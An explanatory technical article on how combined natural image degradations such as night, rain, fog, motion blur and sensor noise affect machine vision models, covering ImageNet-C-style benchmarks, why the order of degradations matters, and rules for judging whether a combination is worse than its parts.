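# Compound natural perturbations: how combined weather, lighting, motion and noise affect machine vision

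## Single perturbations, compound perturbations and how they are tested

Compound natural perturbations are ordinary image faults, such as darkness, rain, motion blur and sensor noise, that occur together. Each fault can lower the accuracy of a model that recognises objects, answers questions about pictures or steers a robot. Researchers have measured the effects of single faults in detail since about 2019, but they know much less about the combined effects, mainly because the standard tests apply one fault at a time.

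Motion blur and darkness tend to occur together. *DarkDeblur* (2025) attributes the blur in night photographs to the long exposures that poor light requires, and *CompEvent* (2025) describes low light and motion blur as "physically coupled". In *DRIVE-C*, a collection of driving clips for testing vision systems, Aher (2026) gives representative night settings for a camera behind the windshield as an exposure of 1/40 of a second at ISO 1600, a high amplification of the sensor's signal. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 35 centimetres during that exposure, so nearby objects smear. The amplification that makes the dark road readable also makes noise more visible.

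Rain also looks different at night. It is visible across the whole image by day but only near lamps and headlights at night, according to *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* (2025). *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) reports that drops on the lens pick up artificial light at night, which makes them harder to remove from the image than daytime drops. Rain can also hide the faint patterns of light that, according to *ProvRain* (2025), drivers rely on at night to notice an approaching vehicle.

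Suppose an engineer tests the car's pedestrian detector on three sets of sharp daytime photographs, one darkened, one overlaid with rain streaks and one blurred. The darkened pictures contain no glare from wet glass. The rainy ones show evenly lit streaks from edge to edge, and the blurred ones have plenty of light and hardly any noise. No picture contains a pedestrian whose outline is both faint from darkness and smeared by movement. Even if the detector did well on all three sets, the engineer would not know how well it would do on the picture the camera takes on a wet night.

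### Terms and scores

A perturbation is a change to an image or scene that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, a bicycle in fog is still a bicycle. In benchmarks, perturbations are often called corruptions. A natural perturbation comes from weather, lighting, motion, the camera or image processing, not from an attacker trying to fool the model. A compound perturbation combines two or more perturbations in the same image or task.

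The condition about the correct answer matters more for combinations than for single faults. Enough darkness, rain and blur will erase a pedestrian from the image, and a detector that then reports an empty road has not missed anything visible. A fair compound test must keep the combined perturbations weak enough that the pedestrian can still be seen.

Severity is the strength of a perturbation, often set on a scale from 1 to 5. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unperturbed images. An image classifier outputs one label for the whole picture, and its accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. Its usual score, average precision, is higher when it finds more of the objects, places the boxes accurately and produces fewer false alarms.

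### The ImageNet-C template

Most of today's tests descend from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard object recognition dataset. They wrote programs for 15 types of perturbation in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
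- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severities, and each test image receives one type at one severity, plus slight compression from being saved as a JPEG. Rain is not among the 15 types, though a separate set for tuning models includes spatter of rain or mud on the lens. The paper's introduction notes that people are not confused by snow, blur, pixelation "and novel combinations of these", but the benchmark does not include combinations.

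Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of perturbations. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and perturbations $c$ from a set $C$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right].$$

The formula gives the average accuracy over perturbations, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change an attacker could find for a particular model. The formula also allows $c$ to be a compound perturbation. Fog followed by motion blur, for example, is a function from images to images, so it could be included in $C$ with its own frequency. ImageNet-C excludes compound perturbations only because the list it uses for $C$ contains none, and its summary score gives every entry on that list equal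 weight, however rare or common it is on a real road.

That summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some perturbations are harder than others, so the raw error rates do not average sensibly. The remedy is to divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. With $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on perturbation $c$ at severity $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

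AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and widely used classifier, scores 66% on fog, 89% on glass blur and 76.7% on average (its mCE). Relative mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the decline. ResNet-50 scores 105% on it, which means it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when the images get worse, so its better mCE comes from being a better classifier in general.

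Normalising by AlexNet's error would not carry over well to severe combinations. If a stack of faults makes AlexNet fail on nearly every image at all five severities, the denominator approaches five, and the corruption error becomes the tested model's plain average error, with no adjustment for difficulty. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) already considered AlexNet less relevant as a baseline for current models, and used ResNet-50 to set the difficulty of their own test in *RDumb*.

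Within a year, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to object detection. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* uses the 15 types at five severities on three detection datasets and reports the average precision over all 75 conditions, both as an absolute score and as a share of the clean score. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, fell from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. Despite nearly identical clean scores, the detector kept half of its performance on COCO and a third on Cityscapes.

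The same severity level can change an image by very different amounts depending on the corruption. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far each ImageNet-C setting moves an image from its original. One of their measures was peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which a higher number means a closer match and a difference of ten decibels means a tenfold difference in squared pixel error. At severity 3, they found 26.7 decibels for JPEG compression, 22.9 for Gaussian blur and 12.3 for fog. Elastic distortion left images closer to the original at severity 3 than at severity 2. They stress that pixel error is not the same as difficulty for a model. Still, combining fog and blur at severity 3 clearly does not mix the two equally, and a compound test that sets every corruption to severity 3 may not be moderate.

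### Why the tests stayed single

Compound perturbations are hard to test exhaustively, most obviously because there are so many combinations. Fifteen perturbation types at five severities give 75 single-perturbation conditions. Applying two different types in sequence, each at its own severity, gives 15 × 14 × 5² = 5,250 conditions. This counts fog-then-blur separately from blur-then-fog because the order can change the image. Applying three different types gives 15 × 14 × 13 × 5³ = 341,250.

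| Perturbations per image | Conditions | Images, at 50,000 per condition |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75 | 3.75 million |
| Two, in order | 5,250 | 262.5 million |
| Three, in order | 341,250 | about 17 billion |

Fixing the order of the perturbations halves the number of pairs and cuts the number of triples to a sixth, which is still 56,875. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) also fix the order, but they count "absent" as a sixth level for every type. Four types then give 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations, all of which they ran on 10,000 small images. The same scheme with all 15 types would give about 470 billion.

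Press and colleagues show how much computation even pairs of perturbations can require. To find pairs of known difficulty, they divided the severity scale from 0 to 5 into steps of 0.25, which gives 21 levels. Fifteen perturbation types in ordered pairs, with 21 levels for each type, give 92,610 combinations. They ran ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for each combination, more than 463 million perturbed images in all, just to prepare the benchmark. The problem is worse for large models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text), has 42 perturbations at three severities and seven further changes without a severity scale, or 133 settings for each model and dataset. To keep testing manageable, it uses a fifth of the images. Ordered pairs of the 42 perturbations would need 15,498 settings. Sampling schemes can drastically reduce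 the number of combinations to run. Covering arrays, for example, include each pairing of settings at least once.

Engineers can also use single-perturbation tests to identify what to fix, whereas a low score under fog, blur and noise together does not reveal which of them did the damage unless the single scores are available for comparison. Becker and colleagues kept to single degradations in their main experiments to isolate the meaning of severity and stay comparable with earlier work. Many combinations are also worthless as tests because, as Arif and colleagues note, they degrade the image beyond anything of practical interest. Single tests may also be a decent proxy for natural conditions. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors which improved on their synthetic benchmark also improved on natural distortions such as rain, snow and fog. This finding supports using single tests to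 rank models, but not to estimate the accuracy of any one model on a wet night.

### What "mixed" can mean

Papers use "mixed", "mixture" and "compound" for quite different test designs, and their results are easy to misread as a consequence.

In a stacked test, every image carries several perturbations at once. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning, uses "mixture" in this sense, with recipes such as night capture and wet-lens motion. *GlobalForge* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, applies chains of one to five operations, drawn at random with replacement from a pool of seven. Its "compound" label is slightly too broad, because chains of length one contain a single perturbation and one in seven chains of length two applies the same operation twice.

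In a randomly assigned test, the set contains many perturbations but each image gets only one. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, call their version a "mixed-corruption" benchmark and assign the types to the images in rotation. *CLEAR* (2026) draws one of 16 types for each example. Such a set is an efficient way to estimate average performance under single perturbations, but it does not measure performance under combinations. A classifier that scores 60% in fog and 50% under blur will score about 55% on a set with half of each, whether its accuracy on images with both fog and blur is 45% or 5%.

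In a stream, perturbations follow one another over time. This design is used in test-time adaptation, the practice of updating a model on unlabelled images while it is in use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard protocol, in which the 15 ImageNet-C types arrive in a fixed order, with 5,000 images of each and an abrupt change between types. The protocol is difficult because updates made on snow images can worsen the model's later performance on fog images, even though no single image need contain both. Some streams also use batches drawn from several perturbations, which the survey calls mixed distributional shifts, but each image may still have only one perturbation.

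The designs can overlap. For example, Press and colleagues built a stream of images that applies two perturbations to each image and gradually weakens one while strengthening the other, much as fog gives way to rain. A model may fail on this stream because the perturbations are combined or because they change over time, and the stream score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Current practice

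Single-perturbation testing remains common in work from the past year. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), like earlier papers, uses the 15 ImageNet-C types one at a time at severity 5, for a total of 750,000 test images. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) evaluate a new training method by mCE on ImageNet-C and three of its variants. On ImageNet-C, the method lowers the mCE of ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier, from 53.6% to 50.7%. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested models that explain their answers through named concepts. They applied ten perturbation types separately at five severities, and accuracy fell by up to 66 percentage points on ImageNet and 73 on a dataset of bird species. Because single perturbations still cause such large losses, it is understandable that many researchers have not moved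 on to testing pairs.

These examples are not a complete survey. Arif and colleagues write that robustness testing typically evaluates perturbations in isolation, and *GlobalForge* describes existing benchmarks for AI-generated images as either single-fault or uncontrolled. But both papers introduce their own compound tests, which is a reason to stress the gap in existing testing.

The driving clips from the opening scene are a borderline case. Aher applied 12 types of perturbation, with low light, rain and motion blur as separate entries, to ten clean clips at five severities, which makes 600 perturbed clips with one labelled fault each. Three of the ten clean clips were filmed at night. Adding rain to one of those gives a dark, rainy road, which is in effect a compound perturbation, but the clip counts as "rain" along with the seven filmed by day. Averaging over all ten gives a single figure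 for rain that combines day and night. The records include the time of day, so it would be easy to score the night clips separately, though three clips per setting is a very small sample.

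## What stacked perturbations do to an image, and why order matters

When Aher's software adds rain to a clip filmed at night, it draws the streaks over a picture that already contains the camera's blur, noise and compression. On a real road, light passes through the rain before it reaches the lens, so the rain comes before all three. Applying the same effects in a different order produces a different image, and a few lines of arithmetic are often enough to calculate the difference.

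### From scene to file

The scene is dark when little light from the sun, street lamps or headlights falls on it. The light it reflects then crosses the air, where fog, rain and snow block part of it and scatter other light towards the camera. The lens may focus badly, and anything that moves while the shutter is open is blurred. At the sensor, as *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) describes, each pixel turns the photons that hit it into an electrical charge and then into a number, usually of 10 to 14 bits. During this conversion, shot noise enters because photons arrive at random, and the circuits add read noise. If the light is brighter than the pixel can record, the value is clipped at a maximum.

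The camera then processes the numbers. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which is called demosaicking. It also corrects for the tint of the light, smooths away some noise and applies a tone curve that brightens dark areas. Finally, it compresses the file, which may be damaged further on its way to the computer that runs the model.

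In their 2026 taxonomy, Becker and colleagues sort perturbations by the stage of this chain where they arise: environment, sensor and optics, processing (which includes compression), or transfer. Of the ImageNet-C types, they place fog, snow and frost in environment, the noise and blur types in sensor and optics, and contrast, pixelation, elastic distortion and JPEG compression in processing.

| Step | What enters here | Stage |
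|---|---|---|
| Light falls on the scene | Darkness, glare | Environment |
| Light crosses the air | Fog, rain, snow | Environment |
| Lens and shutter | Defocus, motion blur | Sensor and optics |
| Sensor | Shot noise, read noise, clipping | Sensor and optics |
| Processing and compression | Smoothing, contrast change, pixelation, JPEG artefacts | Processing |
| Transfer | Missing or damaged data | Transfer |

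A second axis of the taxonomy is what a perturbation looks like, regardless of its cause. Defocus, motion blur and a camera's noise reduction can all look like blur, but defocus and motion blur act before the sensor adds its noise, while noise reduction acts after. A test that lists only "blur" and "noise" doesn't specify whether the blur came before or after the noise.

The steps also influence one another. To get a well-exposed picture in dim light, a camera can use a longer exposure, a larger aperture, a flash or a merged burst of frames, according to *Learning Digital Camera Pipeline for Extreme Low-Light Imaging* (2019). A long exposure brings motion blur and a badly aligned burst leaves ghost images, so the perturbation that accompanies darkness depends partly on the camera.

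### The equations

Let $J(x)$ be the brightness of the clean image at pixel $x$, from 0 for black to 1 for the highest value the file can hold, and let $I(x)$ be the brightness after the perturbation. In a colour image the equations apply to red, green and blue separately. The standard model of haze or fog is

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)} .$$

$t$ is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, $d$ is the distance to the object, and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. $A$ is the atmospheric light, which gives the fog its brightness. If half of the light from a wall reaches the camera at 50 metres, a quarter reaches it at 100 metres, and the fog's grey replaces the rest. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses estimated distances in this formula, so its fog thickens with depth,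 unlike the fog in ImageNet-C.

The usual models of rain and snow are simpler:

$$I_{\text{rain}}(x) = J(x) + R(x), \qquad I_{\text{snow}}(x) = J(x)\,\big(1 - S(x)\big) + M(x)\,S(x).$$

$R$ is a layer of bright streaks. $S$ is a mask that gives the snow's opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and $M$ is the colour of the flakes. In their review of vision for ships, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that the rain model treats streaks as texture on top of the scene, whereas snowflakes partly hide what is behind them.

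Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, an operation known as convolution:

$$I(x) = (J * k)(x) = \sum_u k(u)\,J(x-u),$$

where $u$ runs over small shifts and the kernel $k$ holds the weights, which add up to 1. For motion blur, the average is over time. If $J_\tau$ is the sharp image at moment $\tau$ and the exposure lasts $T$ seconds, the sensor records $\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T J_\tau(x)\,d\tau$. A single kernel for the whole picture is only an approximation, because nearby objects smear more than distant ones when the camera moves. Kar and colleagues model this too, by moving a virtual camera through the scene and combining the views.

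Sensor noise depends on the signal. In the model used in *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021), its variance at a pixel with noise-free value $J(x)$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \lambda_{\text{shot}}\,J(x) + \lambda_{\text{read}},$$

where the two constants describe the camera. Bright pixels have more noise in absolute terms, but dark pixels have more noise relative to their signal.

To combine several conditions, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *OneRestore*, apply the equations one after another:

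$$I(x) = P_h\big(P_{rs}(P_l(J(x)))\big), \qquad P_l(J(x)) = \frac{J(x)}{L(x)}\,L(x)^{\gamma} + \varepsilon .$$

$P_l$ darkens the image, $P_{rs}$ adds rain or snow, and $P_h$ adds haze. $L$ is the estimated illumination at each part of the scene, $\gamma$, between 2 and 3, sets the darkening, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. With $\gamma = 2.5$, a pixel with illumination 0.9 keeps 85% of its brightness and one with illumination 0.5 keeps 35%, so shadows darken most. Liu and colleagues give the same cascade for maritime images. The cascade is convenient, but its order differs slightly from that of the physical chain, and this affects some of the results obtained with it.

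### When order changes the image

Two operations commute if they give the same image in either order. Convolutions commute, so applying defocus and then uniform motion blur gives the same image as applying the motion blur first. Multiplying every pixel by a constant also commutes with blur if nothing clips. Haze commutes with blur if the transmission and atmospheric light are the same everywhere, because blurring uniform haze leaves it unchanged. In a scene with real depth, haze and blur don't commute because the transmission varies with distance. At the outline of a nearby pedestrian, blur mixes clear light from the coat with hazy light from the street behind, and the result depends on whether the haze was added before or after the blur.

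The order in which noise and blur are applied changes the result. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a blur then replaces each pixel with the average of a 3×3 block, averaging the nine values divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{9} = 3$, leaving 0.04. If the blur is applied first, the noise is added afterwards and keeps its full standard deviation of 0.12. The scene is equally blurred in both images, but the second has three times as much noise. The difference would usually be smaller in a finished photograph, because demosaicking and smoothing have already spread each pixel's noise over its neighbours, so averaging removes less of it.

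Clipping causes a different kind of order effect. Brightening a pixel at 0.8 by 0.3 would give 1.1, which clips to 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7. Darkening first gives 0.5, and brightening returns it to 0.8. With brightening first, pixels that started at 0.75 and 0.95 also end at 0.7, so no later adjustment can recover the differences among the three pixels.

Software that blurs finished photographs makes bright lights too dim, because their brightness has already been clipped to the sensor's maximum. For example, a sharply focused headlight against a black background might put nine times the light the sensor can record onto one pixel. If the lens spreads that light evenly over a 3×3 block, each of the nine pixels receives exactly the maximum, and the camera records a white square. Software that blurs the sharp photograph starts with one pixel clipped to 1, so the same blur produces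 nine dark grey pixels at 0.11. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) describes this expansion of bright regions and restores the excess light before blurring.

The tone curve adds a similar error. A typical curve raises brightness to the power 1/2.2. If light from a white stripe and a black one mixes evenly in the lens, the sensor records 0.5 and the curve lifts it to 0.73. If the curve is applied first, the stripes stay at 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. This is one reason why, according to *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022), blur added to a finished colour image does not correspond to real blur. More careful pipelines undo the camera's processing first. For example, *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) blurs the image and adds saturated highlights in linear light, converts the result to the sensor's raw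 format, adds noise there and then applies the processing.

### How one perturbation hides or amplifies another

Fog makes noise more harmful by reducing contrast. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 0.2 brighter than the wall behind it and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the difference is five times the noise. Fog with a transmission of 0.25 adds the same amount of scattered light to both and shrinks the difference to 0.05, only 1.25 times the noise. Fog may also increase the noise. If the atmospheric light is 0.8, a dark pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.625, and at the same exposure the standard deviation of its shot noise is 2.5 times as large.

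Small details are the hardest to recover from an image with both fog and noise. Treibitz and Schechner (2009), in *Recovery limits in pointwise degradation*, analysed how much of a hazy image can be recovered when it also contains noise. They derived a size limit below which noise alone makes details unrecoverable, even when the model contains no optical blur. Fog and noise together can therefore reduce resolution without either one blurring the image.

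This effect depends on the order. If software adds the noise before the fog, the fog shrinks the noise along with the scene, to 0.01, and the coat's contrast is still five times the noise. The cascade in *OneRestore* uses this order, adding noise in the darkening step and haze last. Its combination of low light and haze therefore leaves out much of what makes a foggy night difficult for a real sensor.

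Darkness also amplifies noise through the tone curve. With the curve from the stripe example, noise of ±0.01 around a mid-tone of 0.5 covers about 0.013 of the output scale. The same noise around a deep shadow of 0.02 covers about 0.08, six times as much. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) reports that noise is much harder to remove after the full processing pipeline, particularly in low light.

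Perturbations can also hide each other. Smoothing removes detail and makes noise less visible, and Becker and colleagues note that blur can mask noise added before it. Their framework does not infer the sequence of perturbations from the final image, so anyone building such a test has to record the steps.

### Evidence from image restoration

Researchers who train models to remove perturbations have studied combinations more closely than most, because they need pairs of clean and degraded pictures for every condition. They usually compare the restored image with the clean original, again using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio measures image quality rather than recognition, and Becker and colleagues warn that a restoration method may raise an image-quality score while leaving detection unchanged or making it worse.

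Guo and colleagues used their cascade to build CDD-11, a dataset with 11 conditions: low light, haze, rain and snow, each alone, plus five combinations of two and two combinations of three. They left out rain with snow because the two seldom occur together. They made 13,013 image pairs for training and 2,200 for testing from 1,383 clean photographs. Their model, also called OneRestore, raised the average score from 16.00 decibels for the degraded images to 28.47, or 28.72 when a text label named the perturbations.

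Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Additive Composition*, compare later models on the same dataset with their own, PROBE. These are some of the scores in decibels:

| Condition | OneRestore | PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 26.48 | 27.29 |
| Haze | 32.52 | 36.95 |
| Rain | 33.40 | 35.21 |
| Low light + haze | 25.79 | 27.56 |
| Low light + rain | 25.58 | 26.95 |
| Haze + rain | 29.99 | 33.23 |
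| Low light + haze + rain | 24.78 | 26.62 |

How much haze lowers a model's score depends on what else is in the image. For OneRestore, adding haze to rain lowers the score by 3.4 decibels, which means 2.2 times the squared error, while adding haze to low light lowers it by only 0.7 decibels. PROBE even does slightly better on low light with haze than on low light alone. The order of the cascade is a likely reason. No noise is added after the haze, so a model that estimates the transmission and the atmospheric light can remove the haze and lose very little. The cascade also gives the haze a brightness of 0.6 to 0.9 whether or not the scene is dark, so a hazy night in CDD-11 can be much brighter than a clear one. For example, a nearly black pixel at 0.05, seen through haze with a transmission of 0.4 and a brightness of 0.75, rises to 0.47.

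Tang and colleagues also tested whether combined changes are the sum of single ones. They added the change that haze makes to a clean image to the change that rain or snow makes, and compared the sum with the change that both make together. In the compressed image representation that Stable Diffusion uses, the error was 33.0% of the actual change for haze with snow and 35.7% for haze with rain, based on one example of each pair. In the pixels themselves, the errors looked like snowflakes and rain streaks.

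The equations explain why. If the rain comes first and the haze second, as in the cascade, the combined image minus the additive prediction is

$$\big[(J+R)\,t + A(1-t)\big] - \big[J\,t + A(1-t) + R\big] = -R\,(1-t).$$

The remainder is the rain layer, scaled by the haze. Simple addition keeps the streaks at full brightness, whereas the haze dims them in the combined image. The test therefore confirms a property of the simulation that already follows from its formulas. Additivity does fail, since fog dims distant rain, but the size of the failure depends on where the software puts the haze.

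In a larger experiment, Tang and colleagues added darkness and snow to 200 clean test scenes from CDD-11. They raised one perturbation from a strength of 0.3 to 0.5 while holding the other at a fixed level between 0 and 0.8, and measured how much the pixels changed. The same increase in darkness changed the image less when there was more snow, while the same increase in snow changed it more when the scene was darker. The effects were therefore not additive, since additive effects would have produced the same change at every level.

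Both results follow from laying white snow over an already darkened picture. If a wall has a brightness of 0.5 and the snow in front of it becomes more opaque by 0.2, the pixel changes by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If the wall has first been dimmed to 0.1, the change grows to 0.18. But if the darkness also dims the flakes to a fifth of their brightness, the change shrinks to 0.02. Both can happen on a real road, where headlights light up white flakes against a dark background, while flakes outside the beam almost disappear. Whether darkness amplifies snow or hides it therefore depends on where the light comes from, which the cascade does not represent.

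Tang and colleagues also tested low light combined with haze. For each scene, they compared the true combination with an artificial image made by adding the two separate changes. PROBE estimates the strength of each perturbation and how each estimate responds when the other perturbation changes. In 93 of 102 true combinations, these mutual responses were further from what single perturbations would predict than in the matching artificial image. The team started with 200 image crops and dropped those whose artificial version went outside the valid brightness range, so the comparison excludes cases where clipping would matter.

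SCD-15 was built from 2,000 Cityscapes street scenes to test models on combinations they have not seen. It contains all 15 combinations of low light, haze, rain and snow, each at three severities. The models trained on the 11 conditions of CDD-11, using 52,800 pairs from 1,600 scenes, and were tested on all 15 conditions, using 18,000 pairs from the other 400 scenes. On the four held-out combinations, PROBE averaged 35.37 decibels and MoCE-IR, an earlier model, averaged 33.39. Over all 15 conditions the averages were 37.27 and 34.43, so PROBE's lead was smaller on the unseen combinations. Because the only new pair is rain with snow, tested alone and with low light, haze or both, the experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar combinations in general.

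Most of PROBE's gain on CDD-11 came from information about which perturbations were present and how strong they were, with a smaller part coming from how they interact. Without any information about the perturbations, its underlying network scored 28.98 decibels. Estimates of each perturbation's strength raised the score to 30.17, and adding descriptions of the interactions raised it to 30.77.

Order also matters when a model removes perturbations one at a time. In *CURE*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested OneRestore on five pairs of perturbations. Removing the darkness or haze first gave an average of 23.85 decibels, the opposite order gave 24.87, and removing both at once gave 26.65. Removing the latest perturbation first, which would run the cascade backwards, was the better order for the three pairs with low light, but not for haze with rain or haze with snow. After Kim and Cho trained the model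 to give consistent results in either order, the averages were 27.12 and 27.10, so much of the original gap came from the model's training and not from the images themselves.

Kim and Cho found that CDD-11 also repeats a small set of rain patterns, so they made a version with 4,723 different ones. A classifier trained to name the perturbations in the original dataset identified 98% of the rainy conditions there but only 59% in the new version. When trained on the new version, it identified 92% there and 88% in the original. High scores on the original rain may partly reflect familiarity with its patterns, and only real photographs can show how well any of this synthetic weather substitutes for real weather.

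### Orders a camera can produce

Many of the possible orders of perturbations never occur in a camera. Fog comes before defocus, motion blur before sensor noise, and noise before compression. Kim and Cho follow this sequence in a second dataset, applying blur, then noise, then JPEG compression. In *Degradation-Agnostic Statistical Facial Feature Transformation for Blind Face Restoration in Adverse Weather*, Son and Kim (2025) blur and shrink a face before adding rain and haze. This puts sharp streaks over a coarse, blurred face, whereas a distant, badly focused camera would blur and shrink the rain as well. Such images may still be useful for training, but a failure on them is not evidence that a model would fail in the same way in real rain.

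Whether noise can realistically come before blur depends on what causes the blur. Blur from the lens or from motion occurs before the sensor adds noise. But a camera's noise reduction smooths the image after the noise enters, and *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) includes this step in its model of a typical camera. In the 3×3 example, the right answer is 0.04 for smoothing inside the camera and 0.12 for optical blur, so test designers have to specify which one they are simulating.

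Rain and fog occupy the same air, so adding one after the other in software is inexact in either order. A streak just in front of the lens has almost no fog between it and the camera, while a distant one is nearly as obscured as the background. Suppose the background has a transmission of 0.25 and a streak adds 0.4 to the brightness. The streak adds only 0.1 if the fog is applied last, but the full 0.4 if the rain is applied last. The true value lies between them and depends on the streak's distance. Testing both orders makes sense here because they give the limits of what a camera could record.

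Once an image file exists, it can be altered in almost any order. People and apps repeatedly resize, sharpen and compress pictures, and the sequence varies in practice.

Becker and colleagues recommend that every test that applies perturbations in sequence report the order. They also describe random chains of perturbations as a way to produce varied images for training and stress tests. Such chains can put fog on top of compression artefacts, and an automated search that can choose any order may find failures that no camera could cause.

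Physics also reduces the number of compound tests needed. Leaving aside brightness, which can change in the scene or in processing, ImageNet-C has three weather types, four blurs, three kinds of noise and four digital types. These 14 types form 91 pairs, of which 73 combine different groups. If the blurs stand for lens and motion effects, the imaging chain gives all 73 a natural order of weather, blur, noise, then digital processing. Only the other 18 pairs need testing in both orders. With five severities for each perturbation, using the natural order reduces the number of conditions from 4,550 to 2,725.

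## How to tell whether a combination is worse than its parts

A test of fog followed by motion blur produces four scores: accuracy on clean images, with fog alone, with blur alone and with both. Suppose a classifier scores 95%, 60%, 70% and 40%. We should expect the combined score to be the lowest, because the blur acts on an image that the fog has already damaged. To tell whether 40% is even lower than expected, we need a rule for predicting the combined score from the single ones. The interaction is the measured combined score minus the predicted one, so a negative interaction means that the combination is worse than its parts.

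Researchers use several such rules, and for these four scores the rules disagree even about the sign of the interaction.

### Three prediction rules

Let $s_{00}$ be the clean accuracy, $s_{10}$ the accuracy in fog, $s_{01}$ the accuracy under blur and $s_{11}$ the accuracy under both.

The additive rule subtracts both drops from the clean accuracy of 95%. Fog lowers accuracy by 35 points and blur by 25, so the predicted accuracy is 35%. The multiplicative rule multiplies the fractions of clean accuracy that remain. Fog leaves 63.2% and blur leaves 73.7%, so together they should leave 46.5%, which is an accuracy of 44.2%. The log-odds rule converts each accuracy $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, the number of correct answers per error. The odds are 19 on clean images, 1.5 in fog and 2.33 under blur, so fog divides the odds by 12.7 and blur divides them by 8.1. Dividing 19 by both numbers gives 0.184,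 or an accuracy of 15.6%. The rule gets its name because dividing odds is the same as subtracting their logarithms.

| Rule | Predicted $s_{11}$ | Prediction | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00}$ | 35% | +5 points |
| Multiplicative | $s_{10}\,s_{01} / s_{00}$ | 44.2% | −4.2 points |
| Log-odds | odds of $s_{10}$ × odds of $s_{01}$ / odds of $s_{00}$ | 15.6% | +24.4 points |

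The same 40% is milder than predicted under two rules and worse under one.

Ecologists have the same problem when two stressors, such as warm water and salt, act on the same animals. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, explain what the additive and multiplicative rules assume about which animals are sensitive to which stressor. The same reasoning applies to photographs. Of 1,000 photographs, the classifier recognises 950 when they are clean, but loses 350 of those in fog and 250 under blur. If no photograph is lost to both, 350 are still recognised when fog and blur are combined, as the additive rule predicts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 442 are, as the multiplicative rule predicts. If every photograph lost to blur is also lost to fog, 600 are, and the combination is no worse than fog alone.

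Overlap alone could therefore produce any result from 350 to 600, including the measured 400, even if no photograph failed only under the combination. Overlap could not explain a result below 350, provided that photographs the classifier gets wrong when clean stay wrong when perturbed.

The log-odds rule assumes that each photograph supplies some amount of evidence on a hidden scale, each perturbation removes a fixed amount, and the classifier is right if enough remains. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the idea with memory, where effects that add up in memory strength interact in the probability of recall. Clean photographs supply more evidence than the classifier needs, so fog lowers accuracy on them by only 35 points. Blurred photographs have a smaller surplus, so under this rule the same fog lowers accuracy on them by 54 points.

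The prediction also depends on the shape chosen for the hidden scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the probit, which uses the normal curve, as an alternative to log-odds. In the example, the probit would predict 19.3%, compared with 15.6% for log-odds. The log-odds rule is also very sensitive to clean accuracy near 100%. If the clean score were 99%, its prediction would fall to 3.4%, while the additive and multiplicative predictions would fall only to 31% and 42.4%.

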